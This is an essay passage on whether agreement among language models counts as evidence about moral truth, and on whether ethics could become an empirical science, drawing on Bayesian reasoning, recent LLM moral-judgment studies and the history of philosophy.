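How strong the evidence from agreement is depends on how the models came to agree. Suppose we think an act is as likely to be wrong as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. A witness who gets such questions right two times out of three then tells us that it is wrong. The witness is twice as likely to say this if the act is wrong as if it isn't, so the odds become 2 to 1. If five such witnesses independently say the act is wrong, the odds double five times, to 32 to 1, or a probability of about 97%.

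If all five witnesses repeat what one source told them, only one judgment has been made, and the odds are 2 to 1 (a probability of about 67%) however many repeat it. If we have already taken the source's view into account, their testimony adds no evidence.

We seldom know whether witnesses have copied. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all five copied the same source and a 90% chance that they are independent. If the act is wrong, the probability that all five say so is 32/243 if they are independent and 2/3, or 162/243, if they copied. If the act isn't wrong, the figures are 1/243 and 81/243. Their agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the act is wrong by (0.9 × 32 + 0.1 × 162)/(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81) = 45/9 = 5, which gives a probability of 83%, compared with 97% if they were certain to be independent. A small chance of copying makes a large difference because unanimity is evidence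 of copying. If the chance of copying is 50%, the probability that the act is wrong is only 70%.

Language models are much like witnesses who copied their testimony. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, expect the models' training text to overlap substantially, though developers don't publish enough to allow an exact comparison. Developers also tend to reward the same cautious, helpful manner in post-training. Some models learn directly from others. Kaleido learned its moral considerations from GPT-4, and in 2023 researchers at Stanford trained a model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. Newer models also learn from a web that contains a great deal of text by older ones.

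A philosopher who consults these models often already knows the views in their training text, because she grew up among the people who wrote it. She hasn't read all of it, though, so she may still learn from a model about a widespread judgment she had overlooked. One good model would serve that purpose nearly as well as five.

### How far models agree

Neuman and colleagues put the same questions to models from eight developers, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1. All eight ranked care and fairness as the top two of the five moral foundations and purity (another name for sanctity) last. Seven would divert the trolley, and one declined to choose. Six refused to push the man off the footbridge, while Gemini 2.5 Pro would push him because the numbers of lives lost and saved were the same. All eight approved of a husband who steals a drug he can't afford in order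 to save his wife's life.

The models agreed much less about an overcrowded lifeboat, where they had to choose one of nine people to leave behind. Four chose an artist, three a grandmother and one an able-bodied sailor. The trolley problem and the stolen drug are among the most discussed cases in moral philosophy and psychology, so it's unsurprising that models trained on the same discussions answer them alike. But the lifeboat may also be a harder case, on which careful, independent judges would disagree too.

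The ranking of the foundations gives more reason for suspicion. It resembles the profile that psychologists associate with political liberals, and a religious conservative might attribute it to the views of the people who wrote the developers' guidelines. Neuman and colleagues say that they can't separate the effects of the original training text, the safety training and the wording of the question. Until someone separates them, the conservative has little reason to treat the eight models' rankings as eight separate pieces of evidence against the importance of purity.

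Models also agree with each other more than people do. Machidon and colleagues found that two leading models gave the same verdict on a moral question 91% of the time on average, compared with 88% for two human annotators. Models could agree more without being more accurate if each has learned the average of many people's opinions, because averaging reduces the effect of the unusual opinions that make individuals differ. Similar post-training might explain why the models' reasons resembled each other's more than they resembled people's, which averaging explains less easily.

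Evidence from different languages is mixed. In the study by Neuman and colleagues, DeepSeek's answers matched those of most American models, but like them it had learned from a great deal of English text. Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave 19 models trolley-style dilemmas in more than 100 languages and found that how closely the models matched people's preferences varied significantly between languages. Even if a single model gave the same verdict in Hindi and Swedish, the two answers wouldn't be independent evidence, because the same weights produced both.

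Even a single model may give conflicting answers about the same case when the questions are worded differently. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small models four scenarios, each with several differently worded questions. In one, a woman with dementia wakes every morning asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. The researchers phrased three questions about this case in terms of duty, translated each model's answers into formal logic and checked them for conflicts. Seven of the nine pairs of answers conflicted. In two of the other scenarios, the duty-based questions produced no conflicts.

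The 78% figure probably overstates the problem. One question asked about lying to the mother and another about telling her the truth, so we would expect different answers. In the conflict that the researchers explain in detail, the verdict depends on motives and consequences in one answer and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. Many sensible people would say both. The larger models from 2026 that Kilov and colleagues tested also listed fairly consistent features when irrelevant details changed.

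When a model's verdict depends on the wording of the question, it is less reliable as well as less independent of other models' verdicts. If five independent models were each right only 55% of the time, their agreement would raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 73%, well short of the 97% that more reliable models would give.

### Models trained on separate texts

Researchers could make the models more independent by training them on texts by writers who never read each other. They might train one model on ancient Greek and Latin writing and another on Chinese writing from before the two traditions had much contact. They could then describe the same acts to both in plain terms, such as a man taking grain that his neighbour had stored for the winter, and compare the directions in each model that separate approved acts from condemned ones. If the two models agreed, it couldn't be because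 they had copied from a common text.

This would be difficult to do well. Surviving Greek literature from Homer to the fall of Constantinople comes to roughly a hundred million words, while developers train current models on trillions, so models trained only on ancient texts might understand too little to be useful. The researchers would also have to decide which words in the two languages mean "wrong", and Moral Twin Earth shows how much can depend on that choice.

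Agreement between the two models could also have other explanations. Most of the authors in both traditions were educated men from households with servants or slaves, so the models might agree about obedience because their authors benefited from it. And if Street is right, natural selection shaped the inclinations these authors shared long before anyone could write. Keeping the texts separate would rule out copying from books, but not inheritance from common ancestors. Even so, agreement would count against the view that the models' shared morality is only a product of the modern internet.

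A model that disagreed with its training text would be stronger evidence than two models that agreed with each other. Jeremy Bentham went against his society in this way around 1785, when he wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, which was then a capital offence in England. He never published it, and most people in his country now accept his conclusion. Suppose researchers trained a model on English writing from before 1700, after removing the few protests against slavery, and it condemned the slave trade. It might do so because the same writers condemned kidnapping, which the trade depended on. We couldn't say that the model had copied its verdict from the text or that raters had rewarded it.

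The researchers would have to state the test in advance and count the failures. A model that condemns slavery might also condemn lending money at interest, religious toleration and the theatre. If it produced forty unpopular verdicts and we now accept six of them, its success with slavery would be much less impressive than if we accepted thirty. Someone who knows the modern answer can also word a case to invite it, perhaps by mentioning a captive's weeping children. People who don't know the experiment's purpose should therefore write the cases.

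### Vindication and persuasion

A test with old texts can only show that a model reached views we already hold. The optimist would like a model to reach an unpopular view today and turn out to be right. Suppose a future model argues that it is wrong for people to leave a large inheritance to their children, and after thirty years most people agree. Perhaps its argument showed that the view was right, or perhaps the model was just persuasive.

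The change of opinion alone is weak evidence that the new view is true. If a persuasive model could win people over to a true view 80% of the time and to a false one 60% of the time, its success would multiply the odds that the view is true by only 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3. People can also be won over to terrible views. The Georgia colony banned slavery in 1735 and lifted the ban in 1751 after settlers campaigned against it, and those settlers could have cited the change as evidence that they were right.

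We can look for signs that people were persuaded by the argument itself. Researchers could ask the model to defend inheritance with equal effort and see whether it persuades as many people. They could restate its argument against inheritance in dull prose, present it alongside the best objections, and check whether readers still accept it a year later. It would be a good sign if people with fortunes to leave were also persuaded, and a better one if some people who had never heard of the model reached the same view for the same reasons.

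None of this replaces judging the argument itself. It might rest on a factual premise, that large inheritances give some children advantages they did nothing to earn, and a bridge premise, that such advantages are unfair. Economists could check the first, but we would have to assess the second with our own moral judgment. Moral questions have nothing like the result of a Go game to settle them, so people who call an unpopular moral view vindicated are relying on their current moral judgment.

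If an argument is good, we can accept its conclusion whether or not a model produced it. A model's record would matter when it next produced an unpopular view that nobody had yet found a good argument for or against. If most of its earlier unpopular views had turned out to have strong arguments behind them, and people hadn't reached those views by copying the model, we would have a reason to take the new one seriously. Agreement among models that learned from the same text could not give us such a reason.

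An antirealist could accept all of this. Non-cognitivists would say that models agree because people expressed similar attitudes in the training text, and error theorists could treat the agreement about wrongness as most of us treat the agreement about Leo. If models trained on separate texts agreed, an antirealist could reply that most societies need rules against violence and theft because people everywhere are easily hurt and depend on each other. Different societies have also developed money, but that doesn't show that prices existed before people traded.

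Realists and antirealists can therefore both explain the agreement among today's models by saying that the models learned from people. They differ over why people agree, and more models trained on the same text would provide no further evidence about that. The model that condemned the slave trade gave an argument that either of them could have used against a slave trader. The realist would say that the model had identified a moral fact the writers of its text had missed, while the antirealist would say that it had identified a conflict between the writers' attitudes to kidnapping and to slavery.

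## Whether ethics could become an empirical science

Perhaps moral questions only seem different from scientific ones because people haven't yet found a way to settle them. In the 1720s, astronomers disagreed about whether the Earth is flattened at the poles, as Isaac Newton's theory implied, or stretched, as some French measurements suggested. Both sides accepted that a degree of latitude would be longer near the poles if the Earth was flattened and shorter if it was stretched. In 1736 a French expedition went to Lapland to measure a degree there. They found that it was longer than a degree in France, and the dispute soon ended.

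Newton called his subject natural philosophy. At the beginning of the twentieth century, many universities still divided their teaching mainly into natural and moral philosophy, according to notes on Bertrand Russell from Lander University. Natural philosophy has since become the natural sciences, so moral philosophy might become an empirical science too.

Russell wrote in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) that once people can have definite knowledge of a subject, they stop calling it philosophy and treat it as a science. In *Ifs and Cans*, a 1956 lecture, J. L. Austin compared philosophy to a sun and the sciences to planets, which form when the sun throws off part of itself and that part cools. His examples were mathematics, physics and mathematical logic. He thought a science of language might be next, and that the only way to get rid of any part of philosophy was to "kick it upstairs"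 by making it a science.

Austin guessed well, since Noam Chomsky published *Syntactic Structures* the following year and linguists now test detailed theories of grammar against what speakers will accept. But Austin didn't suggest that ethics would also become a science, and Russell argued in 1935 that questions of value lie outside knowledge altogether. The optimist has to add that ethics is relevantly like the subjects that left philosophy to become sciences.

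### What psychology took and what it left

Psychologists set up laboratories once they had found things about the mind that they could measure. In the 1830s Ernst Weber asked people to compare weights and found that the smallest difference they could notice was a roughly constant fraction of the weight. Someone who can only just tell 102 grams from 100 needs about 204 grams to notice a difference from 200. Anyone with a set of weights could check this. Wilhelm Wundt opened his laboratory in Leipzig in 1879, while he was a professor of philosophy there.

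The separation was partly a fight over jobs. In 1913 more than a hundred philosophers signed a petition against giving chairs of philosophy in German-speaking universities to experimental psychologists. The separation was also a serious disagreement about logic. Some nineteenth-century philosophers thought the laws of logic describe how people think, which would make logic a branch of psychology. Gottlob Frege objected that being true is different from being taken to be true, so a bad inference would still be bad even if everyone made it.

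Logic did not become part of psychology, and psychologists now rely on it to judge how well people reason. In a task that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, people see four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7 and must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Usually only about one person in ten gets it right. If psychologists treated the most common answer as the correct one, they would have to conclude that the people who chose E and 7 were mistaken.

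Psychologists took over the study of how people perceive, remember and infer, but did not settle which inferences are good. Ethics has already divided in much the same way. Psychologists and experimental philosophers study how people reach moral verdicts, but they cannot tell which verdicts are right by counting how many people reach them.

### What economics tried to leave behind

Adam Smith was a professor of moral philosophy before he wrote *The Wealth of Nations*, and Cambridge students took economics as part of a degree in "moral sciences" until 1903. Economists then tried to separate their subject from value judgments. A. C. Pigou had argued in 1920 that moving income from a rich man to a poor man of similar temperament increases their total satisfaction. Lionel Robbins replied in 1932 that no observation can compare one man's satisfaction with another's, so an economist who recommends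 the transfer on these grounds has gone beyond science.

Economists therefore looked for a standard that didn't require such comparisons. By Vilfredo Pareto's standard, a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Since almost every policy makes someone worse off, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 that a change should also count as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose a new port earns a merchant £1 million and costs the local fishermen £600,000. The port passes this test even if the merchant pays them nothing. An economist can measure the gains and losses, but calling the result an improvement is a moral judgment that the fishermen would probably dispute.

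Economists who study climate change also have to decide how much the welfare of future people counts. In 2006 Nicholas Stern's review for the British government reduced that weight by only 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, because Stern thought a person's date of birth shouldn't matter in itself. William Nordhaus used 1.5%, which he chose to fit the returns people accept in markets. After a century the weight is about 0.90 (1/1.001¹⁰⁰) on Stern's figure and about 0.23 (1/1.015¹⁰⁰) on Nordhaus's, so the same loss of welfare in 2106 counts about four times as much for Stern. Nordhaus can't find out by measuring market returns whether governments ought to be guided by them.

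Economics makes testable predictions about prices, incentives and trade. But whenever economists recommend a policy, they also need to make judgments about fairness and the future, and they have no special method for doing so.

### Handing ethics to the biologists

In *Sociobiology* (1975), the biologist E. O. Wilson suggested that the time might have come for ethics to be "removed temporarily from the hands of the philosophers". According to The New Atlantis (2013), he was still advocating something like this in 2012. Wilson thought that philosophers who consult their intuitions are consulting emotional centres in the brain that natural selection shaped, so biologists were better placed to explain those intuitions.

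In the 1990s the philosopher Philip Kitcher distinguished four things that a biologist might hope to do for ethics. They could explain how people came to have moral concepts, or supply facts that lead to new conclusions when combined with moral principles we already accept. More ambitiously, they could settle what moral claims are about, or discover new basic principles. Kitcher had no objection to the first two, but he thought Wilson had failed to support the more ambitious claims.

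Kitcher criticized Wilson's proposal that the survival of the human gene pool is a cardinal value. He imagined a disaster after which the gene pool would survive only if two particular people had a child, and one of them was unwilling. Wilson's principle seems to require the willing one to use force. We recognize that this would be monstrous by using the kind of moral judgment that Wilson wanted to take away from philosophers.

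Kitcher's distinctions apply equally well to language models. Researchers can try to explain how a model came to separate cruel acts from kind ones, and they can supply facts for arguments like the one about the school that marks its pupils unfairly. But if they proposed a new basic principle on the basis of a direction they found in Qwen, we would have to test the principle as Kitcher tested Wilson's.

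Thomas Nagel made a more general reply in *Ethics as an Autonomous Theoretical Subject* (1978). He says that biology can teach us a great deal about ethics if ethics is only a pattern of behaviour accompanied by emotions, but much less if it is an inquiry with its own standards of criticism. He points out that nobody has proposed a biological theory of mathematics. People began with instinctive beliefs about number and size and improved them by reasoning and measuring. Nagel thinks we have also been correcting our instinctive moral responses, and that some ideas about liberty and equality that now seem obvious may once have been radical discoveries.

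If Nagel is right, a model's moral concept is at best a record of an unfinished inquiry. Even a perfect account of how chemists thought about fire in 1750 would have included phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. But in comparing ethics with mathematics, Nagel assumes that ethics has methods for finding such errors, which Wilson doubted. Nagel accepts that progress in ethics is slow and uncertain, and that the amount of disagreement makes people doubt there is anything to discover.

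The political scientist James Q. Wilson wanted a role for social science instead. According to Soames (2023), in *Is There a Social Science of Morality?*, the central philosophical claim of Wilson's *The Moral Sense* is that we have empirical knowledge of moral facts, which social scientists can deepen. The book attributes our moral sense to innate endowment and early family life, and doesn't claim that this sense yields a detailed set of universal rules, which makes it more cautious than the biologist's proposal. But a taste for revenge might have the same origins as sympathy, and we would still have to decide which to trust.

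### Neural networks and moral knowledge

Long before anyone looked for moral directions in a language model, the philosopher Paul Churchland thought that the brain, itself a neural network, stored moral knowledge. In *Rules*, Churchland argues that people can't be relying mainly on rules to act morally. His Aunt Betty lost all her language after a stroke and could no longer understand a rule, but she still comforted crying children and divided pastries fairly.

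He thinks such knowledge is stored in the strengths of the connections between neurons. He illustrates this with a toy network that recognises emotions in faces. Its 4,096 input cells each connect to all 80 cells of a middle layer, making 327,680 connections. Training adjusts their strengths until a happy face activates one of five output cells and a sad face activates another, although nobody has given the network a rule about mouths or eyebrows. Similarly, a child who sees Johnny take a banana from Michael's lunch bag matches the scene to a prototype of theft and immediately tells Johnny off.

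Churchland compares moral learning to scientific learning, since people replace a prototype that doesn't fit. The child will change her mind if she learns that Michael had stolen the banana from Johnny that morning. Her mistake was about who owned the banana, so a fact is enough to correct it. In Churchland's other example, abortion, one side sees an early fetus as a mindless clutch of cells and the other sees a defenceless person. Some of that argument is about facts, or at least about whether souls exist. But two people who agreed about all of that could still choose different prototypes, and further observations might never surprise either of them. Whoever trains the toy network can correct it because they already know which faces are happy.

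Churchland doesn't claim to have solved this problem. He says he isn't trying to deduce moral rules from how the brain works, and that this knowledge can't replace the long process of moral learning, though it may help us improve that process.

His student William Casebeer was more ambitious. In *Natural Ethical Facts* (2001), he combined a neural-network account of moral thinking with a biological theory of functions. On such theories, a trait's function is roughly the effect that explains why natural selection has recently preserved it, such as pumping blood in the case of the heart. Casebeer proposed to reduce moral claims to claims about functions, so that living well means functioning properly, much as Aristotle thought. He concluded that our functions support deep friendships, relieving suffering, telling the truth and organising society democratically.

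The functions on this list are suspiciously easy to approve of. If selection has also preserved a tendency to distrust strangers, because distrustful groups kept more of their food, then distrusting strangers is one of our functions too. Casebeer would have to approve of it or find another reason to leave it off the list.

Casebeer thinks Hume's and Moore's arguments can't block his reduction. He follows W. V. Quine, who denied a sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact. Quine's view may weaken Moore's argument, which depends on what words mean. But "we ought to do what selection has recently preserved us for doing" is still a bridge premise, whatever we think about meaning, and the case of the strangers is a good reason to reject it.

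### Ethics as an algorithm

*Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more recent programme that doesn't depend on evolution. It is modelled on David Marr's work on vision, which treated seeing as an algorithm that turns one kind of information into another. Researchers would state both moral theories and theories of human moral judgment as algorithms. For example, one algorithm for judging a new kind of act estimates how many people would want to do it, works out what would happen if they all did, and converts the result into a degree of acceptability. Researchers would then test the algorithms on cases, in a computational version of reflective equilibrium.

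They give the example of an algorithm that matches donated kidneys to patients and gives priority to those in better general health. Testing might reveal that poorer patients get lower priority because they tend to have more illnesses. The designers could then adjust the algorithm and test it again.

Writing a principle as an algorithm usefully forces people to be precise, but testing a moral algorithm differs from testing a vision program. If a vision program reports a stop sign, we can go and look. Tests of the kidney algorithm can show how many poor patients receive kidneys, but someone still has to judge whether that number is unfair. Awad and colleagues recognise this. They distinguish the study of what is right from the study of what people think is right, and they describe who decides whether behaviour is acceptable as a key question.

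Awad and colleagues discuss a German commission on driverless cars that prohibited using victims' ages to decide whom to save, although surveys found that the public typically preferred to spare the young. Researchers can measure that disagreement precisely without learning who is right. They consider programming machines with what the public would believe if it were free of ignorance and bias. To correct the public's views in this way, researchers would first have to determine whether a preference for saving the young is a bias or a sensible response to how much life each victim would lose.

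### Remembering the questions that left

A list of the sciences that came out of philosophy includes only the successes. Russell noticed that questions move to the sciences once people can answer them definitely, and that the ones left over make up what we call philosophy. Physics and psychology are two of the successes, so they are a biased sample for predicting whether ethics will become a science.

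Suppose philosophers began with 64 questions that could become scientific and 64 that never could, and that every 400 years half of the remaining questions in the first group became scientific. After 2,400 years, roughly the time since Socrates, one question from the first group would remain, along with all 64 from the second. A question picked at random from those 65 would have a 1.5% chance of becoming scientific, even though 63 of the original 128 had done so. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a long history of questions becoming scientific can make it less likely that a remaining one will.

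Failed attempts to make ethics a science are also easy to forget. Nineteenth-century phrenologists claimed to have found separate organs of benevolence and conscientiousness in the brain, and judged their size by feeling people's skulls. They had societies, journals and instruments. When a murderer had a large organ of benevolence, they could say that another organ had overpowered it. Researchers who train probes on language models are much better placed, because a probe can clearly fail on new sentences. But that failure would show only that the probe had misread the model, not what benevolence requires.

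### A check that both sides accept

The astronomers could settle their dispute because they had agreed beforehand how to interpret a measurement in Lapland. In *Non-Religious Ethics?*, Michael Rosen (2013) wonders what could settle disputes in ethics in the same way. Henry Sidgwick had hoped for an "ethical science" pursued with the disinterested curiosity of physics, and Parfit endorsed the idea. Rosen replies that climate scientists and economists have ways to test their theories, whereas Parfit relies on our ability to recognise moral truths by intuition. If some people's intuitions are clouded, Rosen asks from what standpoint we could tell whose they are.

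He uses swans to explain the difference. If we think all swans are white and then find a black one, we have to give up the generalisation. But if we believe in free speech and also believe that the authorities should ban a certain racist leaflet, we can revise either belief. Scientists sometimes reject an observation instead of a theory, perhaps because they suspect a faulty telescope, but then they can test the telescope.

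Rosen also explains why a formula that matched all our moral verdicts wouldn't be enough. Suppose we had settled intuitions about every version of the trolley problem and found a complicated rule that fit them all. We would still need to know why the differences between the cases matter morally. A weather forecast only has to be right, but a moral principle has to justify the verdicts it covers. If researchers extracted a rule like the trolley one from a language model, it would predict our verdicts accurately but wouldn't justify them.

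Mathematicians can check their results without experiments. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to help prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Some mathematicians distrusted the result because nobody could check all the computer's work by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier put the whole proof into a form that let a program confirm that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. Computers have since checked proofs that AI systems found in 2026, so mathematicians can accept those results without trusting the systems that found them.

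A computer could check a moral argument in the same way, and Nokhiz and colleagues have already translated models' moral answers into logic to look for conflicts. But such a check shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises. Mathematicians can accept this limit because they can still agree about what follows from an axiom that some of them reject. Most of us want more from ethics than a proof that slavery is wrong if certain premises are true, because the slaveholder will reject one of the premises.

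### A science of moral thinking

Interpretability researchers can test claims about a model by ablating a direction and seeing whether the model's verdict changes, and other researchers can repeat the experiment. With better tools, this work could become a mature science of how models make moral judgments, and comparisons with people could make it part of moral psychology. But psychologists don't expect to prove theorems by studying how children learn to count, and a science of moral judgment likewise shouldn't be expected to show which judgments are correct.

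Naturalist realists like Boyd can hope for more from an empirical ethics, but it would look more like public health than interpretability, since its researchers would study what slavery or loneliness does to people.

Some ethical questions can become empirical even if ethics as a whole doesn't. Moralists used to speculate about whether executions deter murder and whether lobsters feel pain. Criminologists and biologists now investigate these questions, though they haven't fully settled them. A clear answer about deterrence would end many arguments over the death penalty, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks murderers deserve to die whether or not executions deter anyone.

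### Whether ethics is still young

The optimist can reply that ethics is still too young to judge. Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by arguing that belief in God had prevented moral reasoning from developing freely. He thought non-religious ethics was at such an early stage that nobody could predict whether people would come to agree about it as they do in mathematics. A London Review of Books review of his later book, *On What Matters*, quotes him as calling non-religious ethics "the youngest and the least advanced" of the sciences. He thought many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960.

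The calculation about questions leaving philosophy depends heavily on that date. If the count started in 1960 instead of with Socrates, about 57 of the 64 potentially scientific questions would still be in philosophy, and the chance that a remaining question is one of them would be 47% instead of 1.5%.

Rosen doubts that religion held ethics back in the way Parfit describes. Most Western Christian thinkers have held that God commands what human reason can recognise as good, which is why Catholic ethics could take so much from Aristotle. Non-religious people also disagree about equality, justice, and matters of life and death. These are good reasons to date the start of free inquiry in ethics well before 1960, although philosophers who could lose their posts for doubting God's existence were hardly free to follow every argument. Rosen adds that people in the ancient world agreed that slavery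 was acceptable as widely as we now agree that it is wrong. Even if people came to agree about ethics, as Parfit hoped, we would need to know how they had reached that agreement.

Parfit seems to have become more worried about disagreement. A review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts his optimistic first book with his second, in which he is very conscious of the disagreements among his peers and argues at length that moral progress is possible.

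The optimist can also say that people often have good methods before they agree about foundations. A philosophy handout from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes the view that only trying to reason about morality can show us whether such reasoning is possible. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus in the seventeenth century using infinitely small quantities that nobody could properly explain. George Berkeley ridiculed these quantities in 1734, but mathematicians were right to keep using calculus, even though they didn't put it on a secure footing until the nineteenth century.

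This is a good answer to anyone who thinks moral philosophers must settle metaethics before they can make progress. But astronomers could trust calculus without understanding its foundations because it helped them predict where the planets would be. Moral philosophers have less evidence to check their views against. They can show that a view is inconsistent or depends on a false factual claim, and many defences of slavery had both faults. But a careful consequentialist and deontologist may both hold views that pass these tests and still disagree about whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five.

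The Mises Institute's *Moral Realism vs. Evolutionary Biology* quotes Nagel as saying that no crucial experiment will establish or refute realism about value, which includes the view that there are moral facts. He says we have to judge whether realism makes better sense of our moral thinking than its rivals, and that mathematics, science and history require the same kind of judgment. If moral philosophers eventually agree for good reasons, ethics may resemble mathematics, which separated from philosophy long ago without becoming an empirical science.
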